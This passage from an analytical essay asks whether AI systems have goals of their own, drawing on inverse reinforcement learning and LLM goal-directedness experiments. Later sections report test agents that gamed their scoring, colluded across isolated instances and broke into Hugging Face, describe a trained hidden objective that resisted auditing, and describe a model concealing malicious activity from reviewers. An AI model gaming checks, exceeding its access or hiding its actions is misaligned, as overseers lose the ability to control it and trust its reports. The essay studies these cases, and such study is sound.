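and no smaller set meets this condition. Here π is what he did, π′ is something he could have done instead, and EU is the utility he would expect, given his own beliefs. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and starting the fire costs him 1. Burning the garage gives him 9, and doing nothing gives him 0. If he would get the money anyway, doing nothing gives him 10, so he intended to get the money. If the car would burn anyway, doing nothing still gives him 0, so he did not intend to burn the car. The requirement about smaller sets stops the car from counting as intended just because we put it in a set with the money.

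An observer usually can't inspect an agent's utilities and beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the observer makes the outcome happen and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They apply the behavioural version to a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still continued to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin.

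However, guaranteeing an outcome can also give a system new information. Ward and colleagues report that the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions *in order to* teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look suspicious.

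The definition also fits badly with activities people value for their own sake. A woman who loves climbing would turn down a guaranteed helicopter ride to the summit. She wants to climb the mountain, and nobody can guarantee that if she stays at home.

### Trivial goals and blocked routes

A coffee cup's behavior perfectly fits the goal "stay where I am." In *Intentions*, Minsky mentions that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed we can perfectly predict a rolling ball by supposing that its goal is to reduce its own energy. Anything fits the goal of doing exactly what it does, so a test that counts something as an agent whenever a goal fits its behavior would count everything as an agent.

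One remedy is to penalise goals that don't improve on a simpler explanation. This works for the falling stone, but less well for the cup. The goal "stay put" is about as short as the rule "do nothing" and predicts the same behaviour, so comparing the agent and device explanations leaves the odds roughly where they started. With equal starting odds, the cup comes out about 50% likely to be an agent, so the starting odds for cups should not be equal.

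MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial goals by excluding a system's own actions from the variables its goal can be about. This still allows the goal "stay where I am", because the cup's position is not an action. If we model the cup as having only one option, it scores zero, because ln 1 = 0. If we model it as choosing at every moment whether to stay, slide left or slide right, it gets the highest possible score, which is ln 3, or about 1.1, for each decision. We therefore have to know that the cup can't move itself before we can use the measure to show that it isn't an agent.

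Adaptation is more convincing evidence of a goal. If we push the cup to the other side of the table, it stays there. Saying that its goal is to be wherever it happens to be doesn't help, because it could never fail at that goal. The ball is a slightly harder case, because it rolls back if we push it up the side of a bowl. But if we put it in a shallow dip on a hillside, it stays there, although it could get much lower by first climbing an inch.

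William James drew this contrast in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they just press against it. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds a way over or round it. An informal proposal turns this idea into an experiment:

1. The experimenter picks a goal and works out which of the entity's possible actions is most likely to achieve it.
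2. If the entity does something else, the test stops.
3. If the entity takes the best action, she makes sure that this action can no longer achieve the goal, lets the entity know, and lets it choose again.
4. She repeats this with the best remaining action. The more rounds the entity passes, the more agency it has with respect to that goal.

A rock fails immediately because it has no actions to choose from. An ant heading for sugar may pass a few rounds by walking around obstacles. To allow for entities that make mistakes, the experimenter could accept actions that are nearly the best. In the four-cell experiment, she could also put each new obstacle across the route that the thing took last time, which would make ten successes much harder to explain by a slope.

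The test fails if the entity knows about it and wants to hide its goal, because it can choose a worse action in the first round.

### Goals that fit equally well

An entity that gets past enough obstacles is probably pursuing something, but an observer may still not know exactly what. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means using somebody's behaviour to infer their *reward function*, which is a score for each action in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere. If a woman crosses the city every Sunday to visit her mother, her behaviour is optimal for someone who loves her mother, but also for someone who cares about nothing, since no other action would be better for such a person.

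Martin's *Lecture6 IRL* describes a common remedy, choosing the reward function that makes the observed action better than the second-best by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but only because we assume people's choices matter to them.

Other ambiguities are harder to notice. Suppose a man walks home from work, sometimes through a park. Perhaps he only wants to get home. Or perhaps he also enjoys walking into the park exactly as much as he dislikes walking out of it. The pleasure and the displeasure cancel out on every route home, so both explanations predict the same walks. In general, if r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, we can replace it with

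r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

without changing the best policy. Here s′ is the next situation, E is an average over what that might be, and γ says how much the person values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number. In the example, it is positive in the park and zero everywhere else.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can identify the reward only up to a change of this kind, even with unlimited observations of somebody who chooses better actions more often than worse ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of problems, and adds that we also can't learn from behaviour about rewards in cases that never arise. For example, if nobody has ever tried to bribe a clerk, we can't tell from the clerk's behaviour whether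 he or she would want the money.

Experimenters can resolve some of these ambiguities. They could offer the clerk a bribe, or have a friend wait inside the park with a car so that the man can walk in without having to walk out. If he only wants to get home, he will go to the park only if the lift saves him trouble, but if he enjoys the walk in, he may make a detour for it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that if we observe someone in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, the reward we infer will carry over to new environments even if we haven't identified the true one.

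We can also add assumptions about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers two: that the reward is *sparse*, or zero almost everywhere, and that it has a simple overall structure. Sparsity would count against the story about the park, which needs three rewards where wanting to get home needs only one. This is sensible, but it could mislead us about a person who does have complicated feelings about the park.

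For many purposes, though, we don't need the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of strategies in a game can be insufficient to recover a player's reward, and instead looks for a reward that would lead the player to respond in roughly the same way. Like McCarthy's air traffic controller, someone who only has to deal with the player can often manage with such a reward.

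### The man who hates chocolate

All of this assumes that people are roughly good at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer if we don't know how rational someone is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so the policy we observe is π = p(R).

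Suppose a man always buys chocolate ice cream. The obvious explanation is that he likes chocolate and chooses what he likes. But he may hate chocolate and reliably choose what he hates. Let −R be the reward function with every value reversed, and let −p be the planner that does the opposite of what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. Blocking his route doesn't help. If the kiosk is closed, a man who likes chocolate will walk to the next one, and so will a man who hates it and always seeks out what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing someone in enough environments can resolve the usual ambiguities if his behaviour is optimal, but it can't resolve this one.

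Complexity gives us little reason to reject the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and reversing both signs hardly makes the program any longer. Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the true one, such as that the man cares about nothing and has a planner that produces his actual behaviour whatever his goals are. A realistic explanation has to say how irrational he is and in what ways. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the influence seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument about realistic explanations is mostly informal, and that their proofs depend on using a "reasonable" programming language.

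Their result matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the man, because a helper who accepted the wrong explanation would take his ice cream away. It matters less if we only want to know what he is steering towards, which is chocolate on either explanation. Engineers often see a harmless version of this, since writing a program to get the highest score and writing it to get the lowest penalty may produce exactly the same machine. The sign doesn't matter for an end that is a thing's own by possession, but for an end that is its own by benefit, we have to know whether reaching it is good or bad for the thing, and we can't learn that from behaviour without some further assumption.

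People make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. Dennett's intentional stance makes one such assumption, that a thing does what it would be rational for it to do. This is usually reasonable for people, but it can lead us to conclude wrongly that a gambler who loses every week wants to lose.

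This difficulty remains in the more recent results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* and the lecture note all assume that whoever is being observed chooses optimally or nearly so.

### Whose ends?

None of these formulas includes a term for who made the entity or for what is good for it. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the firefighter goes into the burning house to save the child if she would stay out were the child sure to be safe, whether or not the rescue benefits her. Dennett's robot would score just as highly on MEG if it had built itself. Kenton and colleagues come closest to considering origin, because they distinguish a thing that adapts from a thing whose designers would have adapted it. But they are looking for whatever does the adapting, and a robot can adapt in pursuit of an end that its designer gave it.

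Experimenters could use the same methods to test whether an end is separable from the maker's, by also varying what the maker wants. They would have to interpret the result carefully for a hired assistant, who normally drops a task when her employer no longer wants it done. She may have wanted to please him, or only to be paid. To find out, they could guarantee her wages and see whether she still comes to work.

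## Measurements and incidents involving AI systems

Researchers have begun to look for goals in AI systems by experiment, though they have mostly studied how well the systems pursue goals they have just been given. These systems are usually *large language models*, which developers train first to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing and then to follow instructions. Companies call a model an "AI agent" if it can also use tools such as a web browser, but we can't infer from the name whether it has ends of its own.

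### Instructions and goals

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems have no agency. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He says AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and that ChatGPT can answer the same question in different ways because its developers built in a random element. He takes the fact that manufacturers adjust a system when it fails to do its job as a further sign that it is a tool.

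James Lewis agrees in his CEPA essay, pointing out that nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when it fails to recognise a stop sign. On his view, machines have instructions, and poorly written instructions cause errors. He allows that a program sometimes devises a plan and writes the code to carry it out, but thinks it is still doing what people told it to do.

The stop sign example suits Lewis's argument because a car that misses a stop sign isn't pursuing a goal by doing so. If a car took detours to avoid stop signs, and found new detours when the police closed the old ones, calling this an "error" would leave out most of what its owner needed to know. Rehak's remark about adjustments doesn't show that a system has no goal either, since a dog that can be trained to stop chasing cyclists is still chasing them until it is trained.

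List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more willing to ascribe goals to machines. He proposes that a thing has free will if it is an intentional agent, it has alternatives to choose from, and its own intentional states control what it does. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, he says we should ask whether we need to assume that it does in order to explain its behaviour well. He treats a successful explanation of this kind only as evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as all there is to being an agent. List does not claim that any current system meets all three conditions.

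List's condition about control is close to having an end by possession. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention controls the movement if her arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. List says nothing about whether voting yes is good for her. He rejects any strict requirement about origin, since nobody controls everything that shaped their preferences. He and Lewis could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

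List discusses the objection that a chatbot may contradict itself from one conversation to the next, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs or goals. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he replies that an accurate picture of the world could help a model predict text, so whether it has one is largely a question for experiments.

### Building towers

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities when given a goal. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five imaginary blocks, running each task 30 times. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but measurements were typically off by about a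 tenth of the block's height, so repeating them gave a better estimate.

The researchers also asked each model simply to estimate the height of one block, to find out how well it could measure when it had nothing else to do. They then calculated

GD = (actual − random) / (full − random)

Here "actual" is the average height of the model's towers, and "random" is the average for blocks picked at random. "Full" is the average expected from a model that measured as well as it did in the separate test and then chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two random blocks come to 15 centimetres on average. If full use of a model's abilities would give 17 and its towers average 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 by making full use of the ability it has.

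Most models fell short, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. All of the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. The researchers ran these tests in the spring of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models, so the scores themselves are out of date.

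The experiment measured only whether a model possessed an end that a user had just set. It did not look for other ends that training might have produced, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks ends. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. Similarly, a decorator who skips the second coat of paint may be effectively pursuing a different end, such as getting home early.

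The comparison also assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model made little effort on both, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score.

### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. On grids 7 squares wide, about 97% of its moves were among the best available, compared with 79% on grids 15 squares wide. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't just drifting towards one particular corner, as a marble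 would on a sloping board.

In one version, the model had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of its attempts and reached the goal slightly less often than it did without a key on the grid.

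Nobody had asked the model to collect useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training gave the model a tendency that neither the user nor the developers wanted. The tendency may be too weak to count as an end. One could test this by putting a wall in front of the key and seeing whether the model goes around it.

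Arghal and colleagues then tried to work out where the model represented the goal as being. They trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to reconstruct the grid from some of the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

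An observer can't infer what someone wants without knowing what they believe, and the reconstructed maps help with this problem. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may have made those moves because its map of the grid was wrong. Some of them would have matched by chance, though, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lead closer to the goal, so even a random move has a fair chance of being right on a mistaken map.

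Rehak says that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. These results count against this claim, at least if a representation is a state that carries information about the grid. They are weaker evidence that this information guides the model. When the researchers altered the activations that the probe read, one layer of the network at a time, the model's moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at certain points in the text. Arghal and colleagues are therefore studying ends by possession, but they have better evidence that the model represents its goal than that this representation steers its moves.

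### Asking models what they prefer

A simpler way to study a model's ends is to ask about them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of possible outcomes, asked which they preferred, and looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would account for the answers. This works only if the answers are consistent. If a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no set of scores can fit its answers. A model that chose at random among three outcomes would produce a circle like this a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. With hundreds of outcomes, it would almost certainly produce some circles.

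Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to answer more consistently. They concluded that language models develop coherent value systems in training, and that these are more than biases copied from the training.

Consistency is weaker evidence than this suggests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* argues that coherence alone is not informative and that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. A woman who can't rank a career in law against one in music isn't being irrational. An actor who has studied Scrooge could rank hundreds of outcomes exactly as Scrooge would without sharing his preferences. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people of every kind prefer, so they may be able to do the same.

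A model's answers are at best evidence that it has ends, and that evidence is stronger if the same scores predict what the model does on other tasks. The scores don't show who set the model's preferences. They also can't show that anything is good for the model, even if it ranks outcomes that concern itself.

### Auditors and a hidden objective

Asking a model about its ends is of little use if it has learned to conceal them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, working at Anthropic, gave a language model a hidden objective and invited auditors to find it. Developers often use a second model, called a *reward model*, to rate the first one's answers during training, and it can have odd biases. Marks and colleagues invented some biases, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on documents that described them. They also trained it to exploit some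 of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired something more general than a habit of adding chocolate. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its replies, did not.

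Philby and Ames revealed just as little at work, but the teams had an advantage over the two spies' investigators. Marks and colleagues had deliberately put the objective into the training documents, so a search could reveal it. An objective that arose by accident might be harder to trace, and the fourth team's failure is a reason not to trust a model just because its conversation seems harmless.

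The audit tested whether people can identify an end that a model possesses. It did not test the end's origin, because everyone who ran the experiment knew where the objective came from.

### Where trained goals come from

Somebody set the goal in most of these experiments, so Rehak could accept most of the results and still say that the ends came from outside the system. Cappelen and Dever reply that training is unlike giving an instruction. Programmers write the code that creates a network and choose the text it learns from, but they don't choose the billions of numbers that result. Training keeps adjustments that score well and weakens those that score badly. They argue that if natural selection can give a heart its purpose, it would be arbitrary to deny that training can give a model aims.

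The history of a language model's training may show that the model has *some* aim without showing which. One argument holds that models learn to aim at truth because they learn to produce text like that on the internet, most of which people wrote in order to say something true. But people also wrote the novels, advertisements and lies on the internet, and training rewards a model for matching those too. The philosopher Emma Borg thinks that language models aim at what is plausible. The two aims usually lead to the same answer, so to tell them apart we would need to ask questions whose plausible answer is false and see which answer the model gives when it has the information to get it right.

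Cappelen and Dever also argue that a model can pick a goal for itself. If someone gives ChatGPT a chess position and lets it decide whether to play to win or to lose, it chooses one and plays accordingly. An obvious objection is that it chose only because somebody asked it to. They answer that people don't choose most of their interests based on an earlier interest either.

The answer rebuts the demand that an agent be the source of all its goals, but choosing to lose one game of chess at a user's request takes very little freedom. Chai and Railton give a more accurate picture of the usual division of labour with a self-driving car, where the passenger names the destination and the car works out the rest. They also describe AlphaZero, a program that became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human guidance. It came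 up with moves that nobody had taught it, but it made them in order to win, and its developers had chosen that goal.

Current models get most of their ends from users and developers, and training may give them a few that nobody chose. Few if any of these ends originate with the models themselves.

### Whether anything is good for a language model

Lewis's definition also requires that a machine serve its own interests. None of the experiments above measures this. A model can score 1 for goal-directedness whether or not a tall tower benefits it.

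Cappelen and Dever think that language models probably have interests. They say that how well a creature's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals, and that ChatGPT has the goal of answering questions. In their view, it would therefore be worse off if somebody deleted it, filled its training data with falsehoods or kept asking it muddled questions. They also asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what it wanted, and it listed five things, including to understand, to be helpful and to correct its mistakes.

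Claude's list is poor evidence, because a model that has learned from human writing could produce one whether or not it wanted anything. The argument about goals is better, but it assumes that achieving an end benefits whoever achieves it, which is false even for the firefighter who dies saving a child. Cappelen and Dever point out that a person's life can go worse after her death if her projects fail, although she never feels the difference. That may be true, but she already had a life that could go well or badly. Applying the example to a language model assumes that it has such a life too, which is the question at issue.

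Barandiaran and Almendros, who connect interests with self-maintenance, applied the conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents. A model doesn't have to do anything to keep existing as long as a company pays for its electricity. Even if a model resisted deletion, it might do so only to finish its task, as Dennett's robot avoids floods only to protect the person hibernating inside it.

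On present evidence, AI systems have the weakest claim to ends of their own when "own" is understood in terms of benefit. If step 4 of the test is right, Lewis can therefore call them tools. But a company could infer very little from that conclusion about what its systems will do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on their behaviour in August. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging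 Face incident*, the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to understand how the scoring program worked. About 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part.

The incident doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's agents had ends of their own. OpenAI did not want them to attack another company, but a broken toaster also does something its makers didn't want. There are at least three ways to understand the incident.

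The agents may have malfunctioned, which is Lewis's kind of explanation. This is true in the sense that they didn't work as OpenAI intended, but it is the least convincing of the three explanations of what they were doing. A malfunction doesn't explain well why they would spend days looking for ways to reach a result, or why they would recruit other agents.

They may instead have pursued the assigned task too zealously. OpenAI had given them a scored test, and an interest in the scoring program fits this explanation well. Similarly, a salesman whose manager tells him to raise his sales figures may start inventing customers while still trying to do what he thinks the task requires.

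The models may instead have had an end separate from the task. Developers reward models for high scores throughout training, so a model could come to seek high scores for their own sake, whether or not anybody wants them. In this test, such a model might behave exactly like an overzealous one.

If either of the last two explanations is right, the agents had an end of their own by the standard of possession, because something in them was steering towards a result. The explanations differ on whether the agents would keep that end if OpenAI wanted something else. Experimenters could investigate this by repeating the test in a secure copy of the original setting and changing one thing at a time.

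| What the experimenters change | Malfunction | Too much zeal | Separate end |
|---|---|---|---|
| They block the agents' first route | The agents stop or repeat themselves | The agents look for another route | The agents look for another route |
| They explain that cheating defeats the purpose of the test | Probably no difference | The agents stop cheating | The agents go on, perhaps less openly |
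| They cancel the test and say that nobody wants a score | Probably no difference | The agents stop | The agents go on |

The last change is the most useful because it is the only one that removes the assigned task altogether. Its result could still mislead, because the agents might treat the cancellation as another part of the test or might have learned to behave well when someone seems to be checking. In the second case, the experimenters would need the kinds of evidence that helped the three successful teams of auditors, such as training records and the models' activations.

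What the agents wrote at the time is helpful but not conclusive. People's accounts of their own motives can be wrong, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. We also can't learn much from the 500 or so agents that didn't join the attack unless we know how many had the opportunity. The evidence so far seems to favour too much zeal over a simple malfunction, but it doesn't rule out a separate end.

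Concealment would be a more worrying sign. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used false identities to try to get somebody to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This is closer to what a spy does, because it depends on what an observer would find suspicious. But the model was apparently pursuing a goal its testers had given it, and it may have concealed its activity only to achieve that goal, so the deception doesn't necessarily show that it had ends of its own.

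### Who answers for the agents

Fourie is concerned that nobody has said who was responsible for such incidents. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He considers three conventional, including the adult who is morally responsible for her actions and the corporation that can sue and own property. Another three are contested, such as the moral responsibility of a nation. The two most controversial concern a single non-human, which might be a moral agent or only a legal one.

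Legal agency is easier to have than moral agency. Moral agency depends on an agent's motives, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system qualifies. The law can give a thing rights and duties, and let it change them through its actions, without deciding whether it has a mind. Having rights and being able to change them are separate even for people, since a newborn has legal rights but can't sign a contract. Fourie therefore thinks lawmakers could consider treating an AI system as a legal agent without first agreeing that it is a moral one.

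His distinction between individuals and collectives also matters for the break-in. The seven hundred agents may have shared one end, or each may have had its own end that happened to match the others'. If some agents took over the work of those that dropped out, that would be evidence of a shared end.

A decision about OpenAI's responsibility doesn't have to wait for answers to these questions, just as a man who lets a dangerous dog run loose can be responsible for a bite even if the dog intended it.
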